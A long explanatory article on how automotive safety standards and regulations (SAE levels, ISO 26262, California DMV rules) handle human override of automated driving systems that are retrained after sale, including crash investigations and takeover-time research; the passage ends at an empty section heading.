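# How automotive safety standards treat human override of systems that keep learning

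## Who can override an automated car and how it can keep learning

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a vehicle for a sustained time. Companies run such systems in driverless taxis and test trucks, and some private cars have one for motorway traffic. The safety of these systems depends on people who can step in, at the wheel or remotely, and on software that changes after sale because the maker retrains it on data from the road.

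Safety rules have mostly treated human override and continued learning separately. When ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, appeared in 2011, a person did the driving and the software mostly stayed the same after the car left the factory. Later standards and regulations, up to the California and United Nations rules of 2026, cover cars that may have no driver and may receive a new driving model several times a year. All of them raise the questions of who may override the system and what engineers must check again after it has learned.

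An override is any human action that replaces, stops or redirects what the automated system is doing. A takeover is an override in which a person in the driver's seat resumes driving, whether or not the system requested it.

### The driving task and the SAE levels

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. J3016's central term is the dynamic driving task, which covers steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing a destination or a time to leave.

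The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a system was designed for, such as slow traffic on access-controlled motorways in fair weather. When the car leaves its ODD, or something the driving depends on breaks, a person or the system must perform the fallback. A person can do this by driving on. Either can instead bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

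That last term can cover a stop in the current lane, a drive to the hard shoulder, or a return to the depot. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous. The ambiguity matters to other drivers because a car that stops in its lane can block those behind it. The 2026 testing rules in the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) *Order to Adopt* require companies to report "vehicle immobilization" as a separate category. It covers a driverless car that has stopped in an active lane, cannot continue, and needs a person to retrieve or drive it. The company must record whether the car stood on rail tracks or blocked a fire station.

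SAE's levels sort systems by who does what:

| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who performs the fallback | What happens when the person wants control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person | The person already has it |
| 1 | The person, with help on steering or speed | The person | The system lets go at once |
| 2 | The system steers and sets speed; the person watches the road and supervises | The person | The system lets go at once |
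| 3 | The system, within its ODD | The person, after a request or an evident failure | The system lets go at once |
| 4 | The system, within its ODD | The system | The system may delay, or the car may have no controls |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system | The system may delay, or the car may have no controls |

The important change for override comes between Level 3 and Level 4. A Level 3 user may look away from the road but must stay receptive, which SAE International distinguishes from monitoring, since people notice a fire alarm without having watched it. After a request to intervene, the system can keep driving for "at least several seconds". It must release control whenever the user wants it, because the user may be reacting to a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 system performs its own fallback, so it can delay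 releasing control. For example, it may first finish a tight curve or steer out of a convoy too closely packed for a human to drive in safely.

The levels reflect what the maker intended, not how anyone performs. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over. The car may have a last-resort function that stops it in its lane if that person never responds, but the taxonomy does not require one. The September 2026 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), rewords the short descriptions of the levels and describes Level 3 as automated driving "with human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". It also states that it is not a safety standard.

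### The people who can step in

The ordinary driver has the most direct override, the steering wheel and pedals. At Level 2 the driver is already supposed to be watching the road, but at Level 3 they may be watching a film or reading an email when they have to take over, and researchers have run experiments to measure how many seconds they need. A passenger in a car without controls can at most demand a stop, perhaps by pulling a lever. The system then steers for the shoulder or stops in its path.

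Under the California DMV rules, a test driver works for the maker, supervises the car throughout and must be able to take control immediately. The maker must train its test drivers in the system's limits and in recovering from hazardous situations. It may not use anyone convicted of driving under the influence in the previous ten years. Results from test drivers do not easily apply to an untrained private owner who was looking at a phone.

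Remote assistants advise a driverless car's system, which still does all the driving. If the car cannot get past roadworks, an assistant can supply a new path. If it stops for an object in the lane, the assistant can look through the cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the system to proceed. California also requires that assistants be able to bring the car to a controlled stop and keep it there, which goes somewhat beyond advice. The rules set no maximum time for responding to a request from a car, but the maker must describe its response times and the average and maximum delay on the communication link.

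A remote driver steers and brakes in real time and can overrule the system. SAE International does not count remote driving as driving automation. California requires a permit for each remote driver, a driving record that meets the standard for test drivers, and a description from the manufacturer of how it assesses and limits driver fatigue. Delay in the connection limits how quickly a remote driver can react.

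Police officers and firefighters at the scene control a driverless car mostly through the company's staff. Since July 2026, a company applying to test driverless cars in California must certify that staff who know the car's situation will answer an emergency line within 30 seconds. An officer near the car must be able to reach them just as fast through a two-way voice device. Those staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the officer move it, or move it as the officer directs. Some cars also have an override system that police and firefighters can operate themselves, which the California DMV regulates. Emergency officials can also send a message naming an area, and the company then has two minutes to order its fleet to leave or avoid it. The deadline applies only to sending the order, so some cars may still be in the area after two minutes.

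Some instructions from officers are conditions for the system to sense rather than overrides of this kind. In SAE's terms, an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign, for example, has only created such a condition. Whether the car obeys depends on the driving model, and a retrained model may respond differently.

The maker can take its own fleet out of service, and a regulator can force it to. The California DMV can cut the number of test cars, restrict their operational design domain (ODD) or hours, or require a test driver on board again. The department must normally give 15 days' written notice before suspending a permit, but it must act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish.

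### Three ways of learning after release

With in-vehicle learning, the driving model changes itself inside the car while in use, so two cars that were identical when they left the factory gradually come to behave differently. With fleet learning, the maker collects road data from many cars, retrains the model centrally and sends every car the same new version, usually over a wireless connection. Bounded adaptation covers smaller changes within limits the maker set in advance, such as a new map or a driver's preferred following distance.

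*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) points out that the output of some networks depends on the data they receive while running as well as on their training. This is easy to confuse with learning. For example, a model that predicts where a cyclist will go responds to the last few seconds of movement, but its weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same, so the next trip starts from the same model.

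California's 2026 rules fit fleet learning far better than in-vehicle learning. The maker must tell the California DMV which version of the driving software each test vehicle runs, and the DMV can ask for the version number again after an incident. A version number identifies a driving model only if every car with that number runs the same model. The rules are evidence of what a regulator expects of test fleets, but weaker evidence about production cars, whose makers might do things differently.

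*An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2022) describes how carmakers improve software in production cars. The maker sells cars with the hardware already in place, gathers data once customers use a function, monitors its safety and sends improved software over the air. Nouri and colleagues write that the interval between versions has shrunk from months to potentially days. Two of the three worked at Volvo Cars, and they interviewed only eight practitioners, whom they found through their own contacts, so the study is better evidence of what difficulties practitioners face than of how common the practice is.

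Safety checks slow updates to an automated car. Before any change, engineers carry out an impact analysis to find which parts of the system the change affects and which safety activities they must repeat. These analyses take so long that companies may group several changes into one round, which delays the field data developers want. Even a slight adjustment to the speed range can require redoing the hazard analysis, which takes several weeks to months.

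Retraining makes the impact analysis harder because the method relies on tracing a change through the design, and little can be traced in a retrained network. Ullrich and colleagues argue that fine-tuning, or further training an existing model for a particular task, alters the weights and so makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. That wording is strong, because only the old results no longer apply, and engineers can still rerun the old test scenarios.

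### How override and learning affect each other

A new model can change when a person has to step in. In a Level 3 car, the system determines when worsening conditions call for a fallback. SAE International gives the example of a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. Where the paint is faded for a short stretch, the feature relies on other sensors, a digital map or the car ahead, and it issues a request to intervene if the stretch goes on too long. The software determines how long is too long. After an update, the request may come later, or on a stretch of road where the driver has never had one, even though the level and the ODD in the handbook haven't changed and the driver's habits still come from the old version. Even a map update, the mildest kind of adaptation, could have this effect.

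Carmakers can also use human interventions as training data. When a person brakes against the system, the car can record what the system was about to do and what the person did instead. These records are imperfect labels, because a nervous driver may brake unnecessarily, and an inattentive driver may fail to intervene when needed, which leaves no record of an intervention. If the retraining works, drivers intervene less often and get less practice at it.

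### Kinds of rule

SAE International calls the use of J3016 "entirely voluntary" and warns against describing a system as non-compliant with it. A voluntary standard can still gain legal force when a law refers to it. California, for example, defines an automated driving system by the levels in the April 2021 edition of J3016.

Europe and Japan use type approval, which means an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Voluntary standards enter this process through the auditors. Nouri and colleagues note that whoever audits an automated lane-keeping system for the European market must be competent in ISO 26262 and related standards. The United States relies on self-certification, in which makers declare that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards and the federal regulator acts afterwards, often through recalls.

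American states can add their own permit requirements. Before a maker can test without a driver in California, its vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in automated mode with test drivers on board, or 500,000 miles if they are heavy trucks. The maker must also submit a description of its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The permit lasts two years. The maker must apply for a modification to enter a new area, use a new type of road or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For ordinary cars, a modification requires at least 25,000 miles with test drivers. The California DMV's list of changes that need a modification does not include a new version of the driving software.

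China's GB 44721-2026 is the country's first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026), which reported the final text. Makers therefore cannot tell from the word "standard" alone whether they have to comply. National rules may also become more similar. In June, China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported the formal approval of the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems.

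### A motorway example

A hypothetical car sold to private buyers has a Level 3 system whose ODD is dry or slightly wet motorway at up to 110 kilometres per hour. The driver may read while the system is on, but must take over within several seconds of a request. A single neural network detects what is on the road and decides when to brake. The maker retrains the network on recordings from the whole fleet and replaces it in every car every six weeks. The sensors, brakes, handbook and automation level stay the same.

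Suppose version 12 sometimes brakes for the shadow of a bridge, and drivers press the accelerator to cancel it. The maker trains version 13 on those interventions, and the false alarms become rare. But version 13 may also brake later than version 12 did for a dark lorry that has broken down under a bridge. Drivers who got used to version 12 braking too readily have no reason to expect this. Version 14 may be on the road before the engineers finish analysing the hazards of version 13, if they redo the analysis from the start at the pace Nouri and colleagues report.

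## 2011 to 2018: ISO 26262 counts on the driver

The maker of the motorway car would normally start from ISO 26262. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 for passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, for the car industry. The current edition, the second, was published in December 2018 and added trucks, buses and motorcycles.

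ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) limits the standard's scope to hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. It excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. Ward (2025), in *Developments in ISO 26262*, traces malfunctions to random hardware faults, such as a failed memory chip, and to systematic defects, such as a programming mistake in every copy of the software. If version 12 of the motorway car brakes for a shadow while its camera and computer work as designed, ISO 26262 does not cover the cause. A later standard, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers such hazards.

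Under ISO 26262, only harm to people counts, so a fault that damages only the car is not a hazard. The aim is to remove unreasonable risk, since nobody can remove all risk. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on "valid societal moral concepts", a phrase from the standard that appears in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). In the United States, manufacturers follow the standard by choice. The National Academies noted that the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, does not prescribe or certify particular safety analyses or design methods.

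### From a fault to a safety grade

The hazard analysis comes early, in the concept phase, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) sets out its steps. Engineers first define the "item", the system under analysis, such as the one that keeps the car in its lane. They list the ways it could malfunction and the driving situations in which that would matter. Each combination of a malfunction and a situation is a hazardous event, and it gets three ratings:

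- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive.
- Exposure is how often the car is in the situation. It runs from E0, which is barely conceivable, to E4, which can mean more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm by reacting in time. It runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. The people involved are mainly the driver, but passengers and people near the car also count.

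The three ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. The standard gives the levels in a table, but if no rating is zero, they can also be found by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Engineers then write a safety goal for the event, for example that the car must not leave its lane because of a steering fault. Every requirement they derive from the goal inherits its ASIL.

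Suppose a fault in the steering electronics makes the motorway car drift towards the next lane at 110 kilometres per hour. A collision at that speed can kill, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is common, so exposure is E4. The grade then depends on controllability, for which the standard gives guide values. The last column is a guess at which driver might fit each class.

| Class | Guide value | Grade with S3 and E4 | A driver who might fit |
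|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No ASIL | (the fault would have to be trivial) |
| C1 | At least 99% of people avoid the harm | B | Steering, with both hands on the wheel |
| C2 | At least 90% avoid it | C | Supervising, with hands off the wheel |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% avoid it | D | Reading while the system drives |

The fault is the same in each row, but the grade is two steps lower when the driver has both hands on the wheel than when the driver is reading. In effect, the maker gets credit for the driver's override before designing any safety mechanism. The maker of a Level 3 system loses most of that credit because the system lets the driver look away.

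The grade determines how strictly the maker must develop the system. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces the standard's list of ways to handle software errors. One is independent parallel redundancy, in which separate software does the same job side by side. The standard makes no recommendation about it at ASIL B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D. A maker that rates the drift C1 therefore has much less reason to build the second set of software than one that rates it C3.

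An ASIL is not a measured failure rate. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain that the software rules rest on the principle that enough rigour in development can reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. Ward reports that some companies treat the standard as a checklist, although it mostly describes what they need to do and lets them choose how.

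The override itself needs careful design. In *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions*, Cao, Griffon and colleagues (2021) list many questions for developers, including whether the driver can take back control at any time and whether the action for doing so is intuitive. They wrote the list as part of L3Pilot, a European project that tested automated cars with more than 750 users. They also want developers to prevent accidental deactivation "at all costs", because the driver may be busy with something else. If a knee against the steering wheel can switch the system off, engineers have to rate that hazardous event too.

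### What a test with 20 drivers can show

Engineers can rate controllability by expert judgement or by exposing ordinary drivers to the fault in a simulator or on a test track. Under guidance in the standard, a test in which all 20 drivers cope with the fault is enough to support a C2 rating. The number comes from a code of practice for driver assistance, which the European RESPONSE projects produced between 1998 and 2008.

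If only 85% of drivers could control the fault, the chance that 20 drivers chosen at random would all succeed would be 0.85 to the power of 20, or about 0.04. Because that is below 5%, a test in which all 20 succeed supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that at least about 85% of drivers can control the fault.

A test in which all 20 drivers control the fault does not establish that more than 90% of drivers could, and 90% is the threshold for C2. If the true figure were exactly 90%, all 20 would still succeed about 12% of the time. Ruling that out would take 29 drivers with no failures. To support the 99% of class C1, a maker needs about 299 drivers with no failures, or 473 if one fails. According to the standard's guidance, a test for C1 may not be feasible because it needs so many people. C3 needs no test because it does not rely on the driver to control the fault.

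C1, the controllability rating that saves the maker the most work, is therefore the hardest to support by experiment. The maker must rely largely on expert judgement and on comparison with faults that drivers already handle well. Cao and colleagues allow developers to sign off controllability using driver tests, expert assessments or both.

The calculation also assumes that the 20 people resemble the customers. Cao and colleagues therefore ask developers to consider age, gender and previous experience when choosing participants, and to check whether the prototype represents the final design. Drivers who have already experienced the fault are no longer surprised by it, so repeating the test requires new people. The 20-driver guidance comes from driver assistance, where the driver was supposed to be watching the road. Most experiments on how long a distracted person needs to take over came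 later.

### What happens when a retrained model arrives

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* contains the rules for changes. It has separate clauses on configuration management, change management and verification. For a change to a safety-related system, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Someone submits a change request that describes the change and the reason for it.
2. Engineers carry out an impact analysis to find what the change affects.
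3. People with the authority to do so accept, reject or postpone the request.
4. The team makes the change, repeats the affected verification and documents the result.

Configuration management means that the company can identify and reproduce every released version, along with its documents and tests. For a neural network, this should include the weights, the training data, the training program and its settings. The weights are needed because, as Salay and colleagues point out, training can produce a different model even from the same data.

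The impact analysis is harder because engineers can trace little through a retrained network. Salay and colleagues add that two networks that behave alike may have quite different internal structures, which makes parts of earlier safety assessments difficult to reuse. The cautious approach is to treat the whole network as changed and repeat the tests on it and on everything that uses its output.

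It is less obvious whether the controllability rating must be reopened. The 2018 edition has no special procedure for retrained models, so this has to be decided through the impact analysis. Severity and exposure will often stay the same, because a motorway crash is as violent as before and the car spends as much time on motorways. But controllability can change, because a new model can alter how much warning the driver gets, how abruptly the car moves, and what the driver is doing and expecting.

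Suppose the front camera begins to fail and the network has to notice the poor image and issue a request to intervene. In tests, version 12 gave drivers eight seconds, and the maker rated the event C2 on that basis. If version 13 notices the problem later and gives them five seconds, the old result no longer supports the C2 rating, and the engineers should reopen the rating. If version 13 recognises motorcycles better but its warnings and response to faults are unchanged, they can keep the rating and record why. To know which case applies, they have to test how the new model behaves when something breaks.

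Repeating the driver tests for each new model would be expensive. A maker that releases a model every six weeks produces almost nine versions a year. Testing each version with 20 new drivers would take more than 170 people a year for a single hazardous event, and supporting a C1 rating would take about 2,600. A hazard analysis contains many such events, so the maker has a strong incentive to conclude that the old rating still applies.

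One way to reduce the problem is to keep the properties that drivers depend on outside the network. Salay and colleagues suggest a "safety envelope", a set of behaviours already known to be safe, from which the learned component may choose. If conventional software limits how hard the car can brake or steer, retraining the network won't change those limits, and a rating that depends only on them can stay valid. This works less well for warnings, because an envelope cannot make the network warn the driver about a problem it hasn't detected.

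The industry's own guidance has largely treated updates separately from the driver's ability to take over. Cao and colleagues ask developers ten main questions about updates, on subjects such as testing before release, failed installations and proof that an update is authentic. None of the ten is about whether drivers can still take over after an update. A separate chapter recommends looking for misuse and loss of driving skill once the cars are on sale.

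### Where machine learning did not fit

Retraining is one part of a wider mismatch that Salay and colleagues described in 2017. They compared the first edition of ISO 26262 with the way engineers build learned software and found problems in five areas: hazards, faults, training data, software architecture and the required development techniques.

The most basic problem is that ISO 26262 assumes someone can write down completely what a component should do. It follows the V model, in which engineers refine requirements step by step into code and then check each step against the one before. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, so engineers train a network on examples. The examples are always incomplete, and dangerous situations may be rare among them. Salay and colleagues recommended partial specifications instead. For example, a rule that a pedestrian must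 be less than nine feet tall can filter out some false detections. They doubted that more training data alone could bring errors low enough at the higher ASILs, so they also wanted fault tolerance, such as several recognisers trained on different data.

The standard also names particular development techniques. Salay and colleagues counted 75 for software, of which 34 apply to individual units, and judged that about 40% of those 34 could not apply to a learned component at all. One technique is to avoid using a variable name for more than one purpose, a rule that has no meaning for a neural network. They proposed that the standard state the intent of each technique, in this case to make the software easier for people to understand, and let engineers find a method that achieves it.

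Salay and Czarnecki extended the count to 83 methods in 2018. They gave a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and averaged over the four ASILs. If a component has no specification but people can interpret how it works, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. If a component has a specification but nobody can interpret how it works, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods, which include inspections and walk-throughs. These figures reflect the researchers' own judgements of which methods apply and do not measure how much safety is lost. They suggest that after retraining a maker would have to rely mainly on running tests, and that these tests would be weaker for a component without a full specification.

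The 2017 recommendation on architecture was that the standard should not encourage end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Such a network has no stable components for engineers to assess separately, and retraining can change its internal structure arbitrarily. The same objection partly applies to the network in the motorway car, which both detects objects and decides when to brake.

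Salay and colleagues thought that the existing failure analysis could stay. A learned component can have unusual faults, such as a badly chosen training set, but it fails like other software, by giving a wrong output for some input. They did want a broader definition of hazard, because a driver who trusts the automation too much can stop paying attention even when nothing has malfunctioned.

Both analyses came before the second edition, which did not resolve the main problems. ISO's list of major changes for 2018 includes cybersecurity, semiconductors and motorcycles, but not machine learning. The SOTIF standard later covered overtrust and the limits of perception, and ISO published a separate specification on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. The 2017 criticisms therefore still describe ISO 26262 fairly well, but carmakers now have these two documents to work with as well.

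### A proposal for cars without drivers

A driverless taxi has no driver to control the car after a fault. Engineers could rate most serious faults C3, but then the rating would not distinguish a car with a good fallback from a car with none. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing controllability into two measurable parts for Level 4 and Level 5 cars. Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

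Transferability is the ability to switch from the main driving function to a fallback and reach a minimal risk condition in time, without creating new dangers. "In time" means within the fault-tolerant time interval, roughly the time between a fault and the hazardous event it would cause if nothing intervened. There are four classes:

| Class | Fallback | Typical end of the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
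| T0 | Seamless and fully redundant | A minimal-risk location, consistently reached |
| T1 | Reliable, with reduced performance | The hard shoulder or another safe place |
| T2 | Partial or uncertain | A controlled stop in the lane |
| T3 | None defined or achievable | Unsafe or undefined |

To claim a class, the maker has to state the conditions and the type of fault. It also has to report how long the car took to detect the fault, start the manoeuvre and stop, where the car stopped, and how often the manoeuvre succeeded. The class depends on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, so the calculation used for the 20 drivers applies here too. Evidence is easier to collect for a machine than for drivers, because engineers can inject the same fault repeatedly. About 3,000 runs without a failure would support a success rate of 99.9%.

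A fallback in the design may not be available on a particular road. Shinde and colleagues therefore subtract the class the maker designed for from the class the evidence supports. Suppose a driverless version of the motorway car is designed to pull onto the hard shoulder (T1), but roadworks have closed the shoulder and the car can only stop in its lane (T2). The gap is one class, so the maker must qualify the claim, do more validation or keep the car out of such roadworks. If the gap is two or more, the claim is invalid for those conditions unless the maker changes the design or the operational design domain.

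Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the car's movement before they have to commit to a response. Engineers would check whether the car moves as is usual for the situation, whether it becomes clear early enough what it is about to do, whether its signals match its movement, and whether it brakes or swerves for no visible reason. The worst of the four results sets the class, from P0 to P3. The standard's concept of controllability already includes people outside the car, although the definition that Shinde and colleagues quote mentions only the driver.

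Engineers combine the two classes by taking the Transferability number and adding nothing for P0 or P1, one for P2 and two for P3, up to a maximum of three. A car with T1 and P2 gets a combined class of 2, comparable to C2. Shinde and colleagues call the rule illustrative and give two alternatives.

The proposal would also clarify how the standard treats retraining. When engineers analyse the impact of a design change, they would have to examine its effect on the fallback evidence and on all four Predictability checks. Shinde and colleagues also warn that if a maker trains its driving model to score well on Predictability, a good score is no longer independent evidence that people can anticipate the car. An independent monitor would have to test the finished model.

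The proposal is not part of ISO 26262 and was published without a trial on real cars or with human observers. Its classes have no fixed success rates, so others would have to calibrate them for each type of vehicle and situation. It is also somewhat unclear how the combined class should affect the ASIL. Shinde and colleagues want engineers to report it in the controllability column, where a lower class would normally mean a lower ASIL, but they say it does not replace the official rating or justify a lower grade. The safest reading is that a driverless car with an excellent fallback would still need development to ASIL D for the steering fault. Transferability covers only a switch from one part of the car's system to another, so it has no class for how well a remote assistant or a police officer can stop the car.

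### The third edition

ISO is now revising the standard. According to ISO's entry for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), the draft of that part went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026, so voting runs until early January 2027. The drafts on hardware and general guidelines went out the same day. The draft Part 8 still covers configuration management, change management and verification, among other subjects, and its scope still excludes nominal performance.

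Ward expected the new edition to be published at the end of 2027. The training company Omnex forecasts the second quarter of 2028 in its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), but it also expected the draft ballot to begin a year later than it did. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), by the safety company UL, includes AI among the new edition's topics. In July 2026, Omnex still listed machine learning validation, driver monitoring and the handover of control to the driver among the gaps for the ISO committees to address.

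## 2016 to 2021: Crashes and experiments test human takeover

The controllability rating in ISO 26262 is a prediction of how people will react when something goes wrong. Between 2016 and 2018, three fatal crashes in the United States showed how such a prediction can fail after a system has been driving well for some time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated all three. It determines the probable cause of accidents and recommends changes, but does not assign blame or regulate carmakers.

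In each crash, the person at the wheel was responsible for supervising the system. The crashes are therefore evidence about takeovers in which the driver has to notice the problem unprompted. Many of the experiments from the same years instead measured how quickly people respond to a request to take over.

### Williston and Mountain View

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, hit the side of a lorry that was turning left across its path near Williston, Florida. The car was travelling at 74 mph, and its driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) explains that neither Autopilot nor the car's emergency braking detected the lorry. Nothing had broken; carmakers had not designed the emergency braking of that period for crossing traffic, and the federal regulator closed its own investigation without finding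 a defect. ISO 26262 would not have covered the hazard because it excludes nominal performance, meaning how a system performs when nothing has failed.

The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla driver's last action was to raise the cruising speed, almost two minutes before the crash. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It warned him seven times to hold the wheel, and six of those warnings escalated to a chime, but he always responded before the second, louder chime. The weight of a hand on the wheel was enough to register on the sensor, wherever the driver was looking. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It listed Autopilot's design as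 a contributing factor because the design let him disengage from driving for so long.

In September 2016, Tesla changed the warnings in a software update to its whole fleet. Above 45 mph, the old version had allowed one to five minutes without hands on the wheel before the first warning. The new version, on roads Tesla considered suitable, allowed three minutes behind another vehicle and two minutes otherwise. After three alerts, the automatic steering switched off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. The problem remained in 2019, when another Tesla drove under a lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, and the NTSB again cited a design that let the driver disengage from driving.

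On 23 March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and into the paved wedge before an exit ramp. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. He had told his wife that the car had veered towards the same barrier before, according to KQED. Data from earlier trips showed that he had corrected the steering there, NDTV reported, but in the last six seconds before the crash the car detected no hands on the wheel. The NTSB attributed the crash to the limits of Autopilot and to the driver's failure to respond, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too heavily on the system. It also found that the car's monitoring of the driver was ineffective.

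### Tempe, second by second

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The system did all the driving on a fixed route, and a paid test driver supervised it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and its cameras:

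| Seconds before impact | The system | The test driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Lidar, a laser sensor, classifies her in turn as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
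| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but withholds braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the driver has taken the wheel | Steers left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later. The system had repeatedly mispredicted her path because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.

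Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, the system only slowed the car gradually. The test driver was the main safeguard in an emergency, but the system did not alert her when one began.

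Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have been too late for someone who first had to look up and understand the scene. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, because she could have seen the pedestrian well before the system recognised the danger. A supervisor helps in this situation by watching the road independently of the system, but the operator was streaming a video on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time that the car was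 moving.

The driver had completed a three-week course, driven the route 73 times in automated mode and received a reward for her performance, so a lack of training does not explain her distraction. She was also able to take over. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. Uber had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

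### How long people take to respond

A system that asks the driver to take over must ask early enough. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency requests, such as those before a planned motorway exit. They had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph while either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper, and the system asked them to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. Drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those who had been reading responded more slowly, and their response times varied more.

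The slowest times occurred partly because nobody had a reason to hurry. But the participants also knew another request would come within a minute. Someone who has been reading for an hour on a real motorway does not expect one so soon and may take longer.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) analyzed 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. They compared conditions within each study, looked for correlations across studies, and combined both approaches in one statistical model. In all three analyses, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they could hear or feel the takeover request, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers were slower when they held a device or did a visual task, and age had no consistent effect.

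The average over all these results was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026). But the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and none of these averages shows how long the slowest drivers took. Martens and Zhang (2020) warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, and that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well.

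In a 2018 experiment that Liang and colleagues reviewed, young drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses and are commonly modelled with a lognormal distribution. If these times follow that distribution, about one driver in 20 would need more than seven seconds and one in 100 more than 9.6 seconds. A manufacturer that allowed only the average time would leave nearly half of its drivers without enough time to take over.

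The setting also matters. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four companies recorded, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis, most of whose studies used simulators. Because of this difference, they caution against applying simulator results directly to real cars. Private owners may be slower, though, if the people in the recorded cars were test drivers who were watching the road. Owners may also be slower because they get less practice, since they may drive for months without a takeover request.

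### From the first touch to driving well

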